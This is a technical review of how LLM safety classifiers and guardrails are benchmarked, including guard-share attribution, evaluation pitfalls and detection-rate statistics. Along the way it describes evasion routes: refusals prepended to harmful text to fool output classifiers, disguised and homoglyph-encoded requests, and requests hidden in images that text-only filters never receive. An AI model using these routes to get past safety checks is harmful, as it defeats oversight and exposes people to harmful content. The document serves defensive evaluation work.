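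The researchers measured these failure rates on finished text that they had edited, so the rates aren't attack success rates. In a live pipeline, the target model would have to write both the refusal and the harmful content. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a refusal at the start of a response made the model less likely to go on to write harmful content. But attackers can influence a model's wording, as they did with the code words in Anthropic's tests.

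Testing a classifier behind a model that refuses can't expose the shortcut, because the refusals are harmless and the classifier is right to pass them. Five of the nine classifiers also give a separate verdict on whether a response is a refusal. These five recognised 98.0% to 99.6% of genuine refusals but detected only 67% to 81% of harmful responses. To find the weakness, a tester needs harmful responses, which can come from a labelled dataset or a model that complies with harmful requests.

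### Whether the training data causes the shortcut

The two classifiers with the lowest failure rates were trained on Aegis2.0, an NVIDIA dataset, or on data derived from it. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) generated most of the dataset's responses with Mistral-7B, an early model that complied with many harmful requests. This left the dataset short of refusals, so they had a second model write 5,200 more responses that declined harmful requests. Some refused directly, and others offered different help, explained the consequences or moved the conversation to a safer subject.

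Feng and colleagues suggest that this variety made the classifiers less sensitive to refusal wording. The order of the results supports this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the classifiers also differ in size, underlying model and training method. The additional responses count as safe, so they could just as easily have strengthened the association between refusal and safety.

A direct test would be to train the same classifier with and without the 5,200 responses and compare the detection failure rates. Ghosh and colleagues trained both versions but compared them only on ordinary benchmark scores. The average F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.808 with the responses and 0.803 without them. On responses in the dataset's own test set, the version trained without the 5,200 responses scored slightly higher, at 0.876 against 0.866. These scores can't show whether either version had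 the shortcut, because the benchmarks don't insert refusals into harmful responses.

### Switching off part of the classifier

Feng and colleagues propose a way to repair the classifier without retraining it. They assign an on-off switch to each attention head and neuron in the network and leave its other values unchanged. An optimisation procedure then divides these components into a larger group that must reproduce the classifier's normal verdicts and a smaller group that must reproduce its errors on harmful responses with added refusals. They then permanently disable the smaller group. For most classifiers, they used 300 examples of the error and 150 ordinary responses.

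Across the seven repaired classifiers, which exclude the two Aegis2.0 models, the average failure rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The repair used only examples with the refusal at the beginning, but it also worked when the refusal appeared in the middle or at the end. It was less effective for GuardReasoner 1B, which still had a failure rate of 11.7%.

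Feng and colleagues report F1 and the detection rate but not the false positive rate, so the increase in false positives is easy to miss. The counts follow from the figures they give. For Llama Guard 3 1B, false positives rose from 79 to 168 of the 1,406 harmless responses in WildGuardTest, or from 5.6% to 11.9%. F1 barely changed because the classifier also detected more harmful responses. For the 8B version, false positives rose from 37 to 90.

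Part of the improvement in these two classifiers may therefore come from blocking more responses in general. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3Guard 8B's failure rate fell from 6.0% to zero while its false positives rose only from 69 to 72. The repair also requires access to the classifier's internal values, so a customer who rents a filter from a cloud platform can't apply it.

Automated judges may have a similar weakness. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether apologies affect judges' safety verdicts, because models commonly apologise when they refuse. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites their results as showing that apologetic language could change the judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. If the output classifier and the judge share this weakness, the classifier can pass a harmful response that the judge then scores as safe, so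 the failure never appears in the results.

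## Counting which component produced each refusal

Anyone who runs a pipeline can find out how many of its refusals the classifier produced. When the classifier blocks a request, a prepared message replaces the model's response, so no response can be both a block and a model refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues use this fact to split a pipeline's refusals in four steps:

1. They set the classifier to return one fixed message whenever it blocks a request.
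2. They count the responses that match this message exactly. These are the classifier's blocks.
3. An automated judge decides which of the remaining responses are refusals. These are the model refusals.
4. They divide the blocks by the total number of refusals.

The result is the guard share:

guard share = classifier blocks ÷ (classifier blocks + model refusals)

In a test of WildGuard in front of Pixtral-12B, the classifier blocked 28 of 100 disguised requests and the model refused 35 of the other 72. WildGuard therefore produced 28 of the 63 refusals, or 44%. Crediting it with all 63 would more than double its true count.

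### Exact matches and saved responses

The match has to be exact because block messages and model refusals use similar words. A program that counted everything resembling "Sorry, the model cannot answer this question" as a block would also count many of the model's own refusals. A tester who controls the block message can also rule out accidental matches by choosing one that no model would write, such as a random code.

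Models word their refusals in many ways, so counting them requires a judge. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two methods with human labels on responses to the XSTest prompts. Searching for typical refusal phrases matched the human consensus on 90.0% of responses. WildGuard, which can label refusals as well as harm, matched it on 96.3%.

A weaker judge can distort the guard share. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of how safety training affects models' answers about culture, human annotators checked 500 responses that a small model had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. If the judge in the Pixtral test had the same error rate, about 25 of the 35 model refusals would be genuine and the guard share would be 52% instead of 44%. Zhang, Guan and colleagues used a stronger judge, GPT-5 mini, and its refusal counts changed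 by no more than one point when it judged the same responses again.

A tester who has saved the text of every response can calculate the guard share later without querying the target model or the classifier again. The text is necessary because a total, such as 63 refusals, can't be divided by component afterward. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow*, a guide to its Inspect testing software, explains how to apply a new scoring method to an old log and keep the original scores beside the new ones.

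### Three guard shares for one classifier

Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested WildGuard in front of two models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, with 100 harmful prompts in each test. In one setting, the request appeared in plain writing, but only in an image. In the other two, the request was written as disguised text. The researchers used two disguises and varied what WildGuard could read.

| Setting | Target model | Classifier blocks | Model refusals | Guard share |
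|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request in an image | InternVL3-8B | 0 | 91 | 0% |
| Plain request in an image | Pixtral-12B | 0 | 36 | 0% |
| Disguise 1, classifier reads the disguised text | InternVL3-8B | 28 | 34 | 45% |
| Disguise 1, classifier reads the disguised text | Pixtral-12B | 28 | 35 | 44% |
| Disguise 2, classifier reads the disguised text | InternVL3-8B | 30 | 44 | 41% |
| Disguise 2, classifier reads the disguised text | Pixtral-12B | 30 | 43 | 41% |
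| Either disguise, classifier reads the plain request | Either model | 98 | 1 | 99% |

These would all appear in a typical results table as WildGuard in front of the same model, because researchers don't usually report what text the classifier received. With the same classifier, the guard share ranged from 0% to 99% depending on where the attacker put the request and what text the evaluator gave the classifier.

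Zhang, Guan and colleagues conclude that WildGuard produced a minority of the refusals when it read the disguised text. The evidence for this is weaker than for the large differences between settings. A 95% confidence interval for 28 blocks out of 62 refusals runs from about 33% to 57%, which includes half. The result also depends on how one counts responses that refuse and then partly answer. Under disguise 1, the harm judge also labelled 13 of InternVL3's 34 refusals and 14 of Pixtral's 35 as harmful. Excluding these partial refusals raises WildGuard's share to 57% for both models. Under disguise 2, its share stays below half, at 43% and 45%.

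The researchers ran the tests of disguised text a second time. The guard shares were 40% to 46% when WildGuard read the disguised text and about 99% when it read the plain request, so the gap between those settings isn't a chance result from one run.

### Images that a text classifier never receives

WildGuard never received the images, so the 0% result doesn't show that it is bad at recognising harmful requests in them. The researchers put each request in an image and used the same placeholder sentence as the text every time. Their software removes images before it calls a text-only classifier, so WildGuard received the placeholder 100 times.

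To check this, they ran the same comparison on harmless requests. Some were ordinary, and others came from a set chosen because safety systems tend to block them by mistake. The table shows how many of 100 requests each classifier blocked.

| Classifier | Where the request appears | Harmful | Harmless but difficult | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
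| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

Each text-only classifier blocked 0 of 300 requests in images (100 harmful, 200 harmless). A classifier that read the images badly would probably have blocked at least a few, rightly or wrongly.

GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, performs about equally well with both kinds of input. Switching to it would close the gap, but it blocked 81 of the 100 difficult harmless requests in images.

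Zhang, Guan and colleagues could explain the zeros because they ran the software themselves. They don't extend the explanation to commercial filters whose workings they can't inspect. Such a filter might, for example, extract the text from an image and pass it to a text classifier.

### When the evaluator supplies the plain request

The 99% result comes from a mistake that is easy to make in testing. A benchmark of disguised attacks needs to record the plain request behind each attack so that a judge can later decide whether the response fulfilled it. If the testing software passes that plain request to the classifier and the disguised version to the target model, the classifier doesn't have to recognize the request in its disguised form. This can't happen in a running service, where the classifier would have only what the attacker sent.

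Testing WildGuard on the plain request instead of the disguised text greatly exaggerates its protection. When it read the plain request, the attack success rate was 1% in all four combinations of model and disguise. When it read the disguised text, the rate was between 25% and 48%. WildGuard therefore appeared to lower the rate from the undefended baseline by 38 to 59 percentage points with the plain request, but by only 9 to 20 points with the disguised text. The 9-point reduction was too small to rule out chance.

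Zhang, Guan and colleagues traced the problem to the implementation they started from, which has a single field for the prompt and so can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. They also examined a widely used image-jailbreak benchmark and the code of four other research projects. The benchmark stores the plain request beside the attacker's text without marking which is which. One project creates a field for the plain request but never uses it, and another stores the two separately and documents the difference.

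The audit found no published result inflated by this mistake. The only confirmed case is the gap in the researchers' own tests, which shows how the error can happen but not how often it has affected published results.

### The effect on other kinds of defence

Some defences don't block requests, so they have no fixed message to count and no guard share. Zhang, Guan and colleagues compared attack success rates instead, giving each defence either the plain request or the disguised one. They tested two such defences alongside WildGuard:

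- ECSO has the target model answer a request that includes an image, then asks the model whether its own answer is harmful. If it says yes, the model describes the image and answers again using the description instead of the image.
- SemanticSmooth paraphrases the request several times, gets a response to each version and chooses one by a majority vote.

The inflation below is the attack success rate with the disguised request minus the rate with the plain one. Each range covers two models and two disguises.

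| Defence | Inflation, in percentage points | Statistically significant results |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 24 to 47 | 4 of 4 |
| ECSO | 12 to 36 | 3 of 4 |
| SemanticSmooth | −3 to −1 | 0 of 4 |

ECSO reduced attack success by 8 to 38 points when it received the plain request. When it received the disguised request, the changes ranged from a 7-point reduction to a 4-point increase, and none was significant. SemanticSmooth was much more consistent. Under disguise 1, it reduced InternVL3's attack success rate from 57% to about 2% whichever text its internal judge received, because the paraphrasing step always used the disguised request.

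Before testing why ECSO's results were inflated, the researchers registered a prediction that the plain request would help mainly at the step where the model judges its own answer, since that step decides whether ECSO intervenes. They then supplied the plain request to one step at a time and left the disguised text everywhere else.

The prediction was wrong. Giving the plain request to the judging step changed attack success by at most 4 points in either direction, and giving it to the image-description step had no significant effect. The final answering step had the largest effect. Under disguise 1, giving it the plain request reduced attack success by 18 points for InternVL3 and 26 for Pixtral. The model was answering the plain request instead of the attack, so the reduction counted in ECSO's favor even though the attacker never sent that request.

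This explanation has limited support. Under disguise 2, no single step made a significant difference. The researchers tested individual steps only within ECSO, so the ordering of the three defences could reflect other differences between them. The ordering held in the second round of data collection, but one of ECSO's four inflation figures fell from 23 points to 10.

### Why guard share isn't the classifier's benefit

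Guard share measures how many of the refusals came from the classifier, which can differ greatly from how much harm the classifier prevented. When InternVL3-8B was the target model and the harmful requests were in plain text, WildGuard blocked all 100 of them, for a guard share of 100%. But InternVL3-8B without a classifier had given harmful answers to only 5% of them, so WildGuard could lower the attack success rate by at most 5 points. With Pixtral-12B as the target, blocking the same 100 requests lowered the rate by 45 points.

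When a classifier blocks a request, the result doesn't show what the model would have done. InternVL3 refused 96 of the 100 plain-text requests without a classifier, but with WildGuard in front of it, none of the refusals were counted as the model's. In the *SelfGrader* design by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, the system never calls the target model after a block, so there is no model response to recover.

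The classifier's position in the pipeline also affects its share. In the four-prompt example from the beginning, an input classifier blocks A and C, the model refuses B, and D gets a harmful answer, so the guard share is two thirds. Suppose an output classifier replaces the input classifier and catches the harmful answer to A but misses the one to D. The model now refuses both B and C, so the guard share falls to one third, even though each classifier prevents only the harmful answer to A.

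A higher guard share doesn't necessarily mean a larger benefit, even in comparable tests. In the four tests where WildGuard read disguised text, attack success fell least, by 9 points, when the guard share was highest, at 45%. It fell most, by 20 points, when the share was 41%.

The target model affects the share as well. If an input classifier has detection rate d, the model refuses a share r of attacks, and the two act independently, then:

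guard share = d ÷ [d + (1 − d)r]

If the model refuses 90% of attacks, a classifier that detects 90% of them has a guard share of 91%, and one that detects 40% has a guard share of 43%. If the model never refuses, both classifiers have a guard share of 100%, because all the refusals come from the classifier.

For an input classifier, the number of blocks is more informative than its share of refusals. Dividing blocks by the total number of harmful prompts sent gives the classifier's detection rate on those prompts. WildGuard's rate was 100% on plain text and 28% to 30% on disguised text. Its 98% rate with the plain request is also a detection rate, but for the plain requests rather than the attacks.

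To measure the guardrail's benefit, a tester also needs the model's response to each blocked prompt, which AWS's detect mode preserves. The tester can then count how many blocks would have stopped a harmful answer and how many would have replaced a refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues instead report the undefended baseline alongside the guard share, which gives the overall reduction in harm and the basis for calculating the incremental detection rate.

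Refusals are also an imperfect guide to harm when there is no classifier. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to design toxic proteins and ran the results through automated checks for biological plausibility and toxicity. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet about 24% of each model's responses passed every check. The checks only predict harm, but the results show why a tester can't assume that each extra refusal prevents a harmful answer.

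### What the count leaves out

The five possible outcomes in these tests are a block, a refusal, a harmful answer, a response that both refuses and gives harmful content, and a response that does neither. Both judges gave a positive verdict on 259 of 5,000 responses (5.2%). Subtracting refusals and harmful answers from the total to find the responses that do neither would count those 259 twice. This subtraction gave a negative number in 4 of 20 tests, so Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted each outcome directly.

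They chose this analysis after collecting the first set of data, so they could have chosen a measure that produced striking results. To guard against this, they registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new sets of responses, and both held. They still caution against applying the exact percentages elsewhere, because the tests of disguised text cover only two models and two disguises. They also didn't test attackers who adapt their methods to the defence.

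A hosted model may add another source of refusals. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* lists the platform's protections separately from the model's safety training. In a different part of the study by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, Anthropic's filter returned empty responses to between 82% and 93% of the disguise 1 prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge counts these as refusals, so the simple split would attribute the filter's refusals to the model. The guard-share tests avoid this problem because the researchers ran both target models on their own computers.

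Outside testers must infer from a service's behaviour whether the guardrail or the model produced each refusal. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) do this using web responses, wording and timing, with an average F1 score of 98%.

Operators can count blocks exactly in live traffic, but they usually don't know which requests were harmful. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for protecting AI agents, recommends using block rates to find cases to investigate and warns against treating them as error rates. Measuring false positives and missed attacks requires labeled examples or an independently reviewed sample.

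## Testing the classifier on labelled data with no model behind it

Labelled examples offer the simplest way to remove the attribution confound, because the tester can leave out the target model altogether. Only the classifier can then refuse anything, so every block is its own. The test has three steps:

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts and have people label them. For an output classifier, collect prompt-response pairs and label the responses.
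2. Run the classifier on every item and record its verdict or score.
3. Calculate the detection rate from the harmful items and the false positive rate from the harmless ones.

Harmful responses are harder to collect than harmful prompts because most models refuse to write them. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compares 33 classifiers and general models, used an uncensored Mistral model to write 1,000 harmful responses and 300 harmless ones. One of the three researchers checked 200 of the harmful responses by hand.

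### Comparing classifiers at the same false positive rate

Many classifiers give a score, and the tester has to choose the threshold for blocking. One method is to fix the false positive rate first. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) used this method on three detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in text the model has to process, such as an email. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

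Two classifiers can be compared fairly only at the same false positive rate. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gave one Llama model four differently worded instructions for detecting injections. With one wording, the model detected 11% of attacks and flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. With another, it detected 93% of attacks but flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts, including 91% of the harmless emails, so it would be useless for screening email.

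The same problem affects published rankings. Harsh and colleagues rank their 14 classifiers by detection rate, with Qwen Guard first. Qwen Guard's labels are safe, unsafe and controversial, and the ranking counts "controversial" as a block. The false positive rates below are calculated from each classifier's reported detection rate and precision (the share of blocks that are correct).

| Classifier | Detection rate | False positive rate |
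|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, blocking "controversial" | 84.0% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31% |
| Qwen Guard, allowing "controversial" | 46.8% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 7% |

Qwen Guard leads GPT-OSS Safeguard by 59 points in the ranking, but by 22 points when both wrongly block about 7% of harmless prompts. It may lead Nemotron Safety only because it is stricter. If its "controversial" label counted as safe, Qwen Guard would fall from first place to tenth.

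The results also depend on which harmless prompts are used. When Biswas kept the 1% thresholds but switched to harmless emails and tables, the detector ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of them. Resetting its threshold to flag 1% of these documents made it miss at least 98% of the injections hidden in similar documents. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports a similar problem with linear probes. At a threshold set on harmless prompts with alarming words, a probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while the target model refused only 4% of them.

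Precision, like F1, depends on the share of items that are harmful. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a vendor's paper on its own classifier, describes two scoring runs on 945 responses, of which 6.5% were harmful. One run had 15 more false positives and one more miss than the other, which lowered precision from 0.689 to 0.568. The false positive rate, calculated from these figures, rose only from about 2.6% to 4.3%.

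### Young's test with public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available classifiers on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts from public datasets, but 33.8% on the 145 prompts that Young created for the study.

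These are accuracy figures, so they include harmless prompts that the classifier correctly allowed. The public set has about 500 harmless prompts and the new set has only 10. The detection rates can be calculated from Young's other figures, but only as ranges, because Young doesn't report the results for the 10 harmless new prompts separately.

| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
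|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard detected far fewer of the new attacks. Llama Guard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it detected about the same share of attacks in both sets. It allows nearly everything, so it scored high on the harmless prompts in the public set. The counts for Llama Guard and Granite Guardian don't support Young's conclusion that every classifier did substantially worse on unfamiliar attacks.

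Qwen3Guard may have done well on the public prompts because they were in its training data (contamination). Young suggests this explanation but acknowledges that the results can't prove it, because the new prompts also differ in style. Most of the public attacks are openly harmful requests or familiar jailbreaks, while many of the new ones use the language of research or corporate security. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and Young wrote it using attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

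Some of the new labels are also open to dispute. For example, the prompt "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" is labelled as one a classifier should block. Many people would consider it a reasonable question, and a classifier that allows it may be right.

Results also depend on what the tester does when a classifier gives no verdict. Two of the classifiers Young tested sometimes answered the harmful prompt instead of classifying it. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, so it apparently gave no readable verdict on the remaining 38%. Young counts these as errors. Waibl and colleagues leave such cases out, and under that rule Granite Guardian's detection rate would be about 80%.

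### When a classifier recognises the dataset

A classifier can score misleadingly well on a public dataset even if it has never seen the test prompts. Many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier trained on part of one can learn its style and use that style to label the rest.

Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, measured this effect by training linear probes on 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. Fomin scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. With a Llama model, AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when the probe was tested on a dataset left out of training. Across four models, AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

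A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the information needed for this shortcut is easy to find. Fomin doesn't claim the shortcut explains the whole drop, since removing 14 features identified as shortcuts hardly changed the result. Whatever the cause, a vendor who trains and tests on parts of the same datasets will probably overestimate how well the classifier handles new kinds of prompt.

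Synthetic prompts can favour classifiers related to the model that wrote them. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful prompts, far more than any other system. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of those prompts. After another model paraphrased them, the small model's rate fell to 94%, while no other system's rate changed much.

### Specialised classifiers and general models

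*BELLS-O* is the successor to BELLS, a benchmark that compared general language models with products sold or published as guardrails. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked the general models, which had no special training for the task, to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The study used 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 adversarial versions.

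GPT-4 detected about 87% of both direct harmful requests and jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. LLM Guard, a specialised product, detected about 80% of jailbreaks but only 0.2% of direct requests, so it seemed to detect the form of a jailbreak rather than its harmful content. The two detection columns in the results table appear to be swapped, because the figures headed "adversarial" match the paper's averages for direct requests.

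The general models' responses didn't always match their own classifications. On about 30% of prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet either answered something it had classified as harmful or refused something it had classified as harmless. So a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how well it would work as a classifier.

The benchmark's overall score makes weak products look better than they are. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the team's online summary, explains that half of the score comes from avoiding false positives on plain harmless prompts. A classifier that never blocks anything would score 0.5 out of 1, and LLM Guard scored 0.7. The score also leaves out harmless requests written as jailbreaks. According to the summary, specialised products flagged these even when the request was for a hot chocolate recipe.

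The tests took place in January and February 2025, and the general models no longer clearly lead on plain requests. *BELLS-O* also counts a harmless request inside a jailbreak as harmless, which reveals false positives that the earlier score did not capture.

| Task | System | Type | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
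| Plain harmful requests | GPT-OSS 120B | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |

Lakera Guard has the highest detection rate on jailbreaks, but it would block about four in five harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. No general model detected more than 69.2% of prompt injections, although Waibl and colleagues had prompted these models to detect harm, not injections.

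False positive rates for Alibaba's classifiers differ greatly between the two 2026 benchmarks, even though both count "controversial" as a block. The 4B version blocked 46% of harmless prompts in the test by Harsh and colleagues, while the 8B version blocked none of the 300 in *BELLS-O*. Model size may explain part of this, but the prompts also differ greatly. *BELLS-O* excludes borderline cases. Harsh and colleagues took all their harmless prompts from a collection of naturally occurring text, which they labelled by applying a cutoff of 0.5 to automatic toxicity scores. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 would raise the harmful share of their whole benchmark from 55% to 91%, so many of the "harmless" prompts are borderline.

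Some comparisons have a commercial sponsor. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers 7,232 prompts and was produced in partnership with NVIDIA, whose classifiers are among those tested. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it publishes the instructions it gave each model so others can check the work. Guardrails AI, another vendor, runs an index in which its own products lead most categories. The *BELLS-O* researchers had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, and none of them is a guardrail vendor.

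### When a missed attack does no harm

A label records what a prompt asks for or how it is written, but not whether any model would do what the attacker wants. If a classifier misses a jailbreak that doesn't work on any model, the miss lowers its detection rate without harming anyone.

Waibl and colleagues argue that a classifier should block such attempts anyway, because its job is to stop anything that could be dangerous, so they left out attacks optimised against one particular model. This is a sensible way to test a product that will guard many models. But an operator with a single model also needs to know whether the attacks that get past the classifier will work on that model.

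Biswas tested this directly after correcting the labels. The source dataset counted any instruction inserted into a document as an attack, including requests to recommend a book, so it penalised detectors for allowing harmless text. Biswas removed the harmless cases and kept 210 injections. Some inserted scams or misinformation, and others took over the output, for example by making the model reply in emoji.

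Biswas then asked two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, to summarise the documents. The models had no other defence against injection. The attacks succeeded 41% of the time on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one, so more than half of the labelled attacks failed on each model. The table compares each detector's miss rate on all labelled attacks with its miss rate on those that succeeded.

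| Detector | All attacks missed | Working attacks missed, 7B model | Working attacks missed, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 68% | 64% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 56% | 60% | 53% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 95% | 97% | 98% |

The detectors missed successful attacks about as often as attacks in general. On the 7B model, 38% of the attacks that ProtectAI-v2 missed succeeded, compared with 46% of those it caught. For the larger Prompt Guard, the figures were 44% and 37%. The confidence intervals overlap for every detector on both models, so there is no clear evidence that the detectors missed mainly weaker attacks.

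With only 210 attacks, the test cannot rule out a moderate difference in success rate between caught and missed attacks. For ProtectAI-v2 on the 7B model, the data are compatible with caught attacks having a success rate roughly 20 points higher than missed ones. The smallest detector caught only 11 attacks, too few for a useful comparison.

The result may also be specific to weak detectors. Biswas found that ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of harmless documents and 32% of documents containing injections. A detector that can't distinguish attacks from ordinary text can't selectively flag the more dangerous attacks. Better classifiers can behave differently. In the *SoK* benchmark, Llama Guard missed a disproportionate share of the jailbreaks that worked on Llama-3.

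### Questions that labelled data can settle

Labelled data can show which of two input classifiers detects more attacks of a given kind at the same false positive rate. It can also reveal specific weaknesses, as in *BELLS-O*, where half of the systems detected less than 12% of harmful requests written as ASCII art (letters drawn with keyboard characters). These results hold for any target model, but only for prompts like those in the test. A buyer therefore needs to test with attacks the vendor hasn't seen and harmless prompts that resemble the service's own traffic.

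Labelled data can't show how many harmful answers the classifier prevents, because that depends on the target model. The stored responses used to test an output classifier may also differ from what the target model writes. The responses in *BELLS-O*, for example, all come from one generator. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* tests each response on its own, as if a user had written it, which isn't how an output classifier normally works.

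Testing against attackers who adapt also requires a model. An attacker who rewrites a request after each block needs to know whether the new version still gets a harmful answer, since a change that gets past the classifier can also make the attack fail. If the target model refuses most requests, the attacker has few harmful answers to learn from, so this test works best with a model that complies.

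## Testing the classifier in front of a model that complies

In front of a compliant model, nearly every refusal is a block, and every harmful answer is an attack that the classifier missed.

An input classifier blocks the same prompts no matter which model it protects, so the compliant model is used to show how much harm those blocks prevent. An output classifier also needs the compliant model to produce harmful responses for it to judge.

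### The steps of the test

1. Choose a compliant model to stand in for the deployed one.
2. Send it the attack prompts without a classifier. Nearly all of them should get a harmful answer, and the answers should be competent.
3. Send the same prompts with the classifier in place and everything else unchanged.
4. Repeat both runs with harmless prompts (the benign arm).
5. Report the number of blocks and the number of remaining harmful answers, with confidence intervals.

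Step 2 has to use the actual attack prompts, because a model that answers plain requests may refuse disguised ones. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Mistral-7B, which refused 38% of them in plain text. It refused 91% when they replaced some Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones and told it that the text was encoded. When they wrote requests in Unicode's mathematical bold letters, it refused all of them, harmful or harmless, because it couldn't read the text.

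To measure competence, Sharma and colleagues have a helpful-only model answer each question and compile a list of topics from its answers. In their automated tests, a response counted as harmful only if it covered at least a quarter of those topics, including at least two harmful ones. Separate checks also had to confirm that it wasn't a refusal and that it answered the original question. A tester can grade a stand-in model's answers the same way before relying on it.

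Rewriting a request as a jailbreak can also change its meaning. Sharma and colleagues compared the helpful-only model's answers to each rewritten prompt and its original, and discarded the rewrite if the answers had too little in common.

Step 3 should change only the classifier. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests guardrails for AI agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, keeps one agent fixed and swaps the guardrail in front of it. But a fixed model can still respond differently to the same prompts. Zhang, Guan and colleagues configured five commercial models to always choose the most likely next token, which should make their output repeatable. When they ran the same 100 prompts twice, the attack success rate moved by up to 7 points, and the judge's verdict changed on up to 28 prompts.

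For an output classifier, a tester can avoid this variation by saving the responses from step 2 and running the classifier on them. If the service streams its responses, the tester also needs to check what the user would receive before the classifier stops the stream. Sharma and colleagues cut each response at the token where their output classifier would have acted. Out of 10,000 responses to attacks, 117 were still harmful after the cut. A tester who ran the classifier only on complete responses would have counted all 117 as blocked.

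The Wilson interval suits step 5 because it works even when a rate is close to zero. With 2 harmful answers in 100, it runs from 0.6% to 7.0%, while the simplest textbook formula gives a lower limit below zero. Both runs use the same prompts, so the tester can compare the runs with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose outcome changed.

### From attack success to detection rate

Suppose the classifier detects a share d of attacks, and the model gives a harmful answer to a share c of the attacks that the classifier misses. Then:

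attack success rate = (1 − d) × c

If every undetected attack gets a harmful answer, c is 1 and the attack success rate equals the classifier's miss rate. An attack success rate of 8% then means the classifier detected 92% of attacks. Vague or irrelevant answers lower c just as refusals do.

When c is below 1, a tester who can count an input classifier's blocks needs no correction, since the blocks give d directly. A tester who has only the attack success rates can use the undefended baseline, u, as an estimate of c. With s as the attack success rate with the classifier in place, the correction is:

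d ≈ 1 − s ÷ u

This is the incremental detection rate again, so it equals d only if the classifier's misses are independent of the model's. Otherwise d can be anywhere from u − s to 1 − s. That range is 5 points wide if the undefended baseline is 95% and 40 points wide if it is 60%, which is why the baseline in step 2 should be close to 100%.

A tester who runs an output classifier on saved responses doesn't need the assumption. The baseline is then the number of harmful responses, and s is the number of those that the classifier passed. The formula therefore gives the classifier's exact detection rate on that model's harmful responses, provided the judge labelled the responses correctly.

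### Three classifiers in front of three models

The image tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues show most clearly how much the target model matters. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which are text-only classifiers, blocked none of the 100 harmful requests in images, while GuardReasoner-VL blocked 98 or 99, depending on the run. The table shows the attack success rate for each combination.

| Target model | No classifier | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 | GuardReasoner-VL |
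|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 8% | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Pixtral-12B | 60% | 59% | 61% | 2% |

In front of Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier that blocked 99 images scored only 4 points better than two that blocked none. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The same requests in text form had a baseline of 3% without a classifier, which left even less room for the classifiers to differ. Because of this problem, the researchers compared block counts instead.

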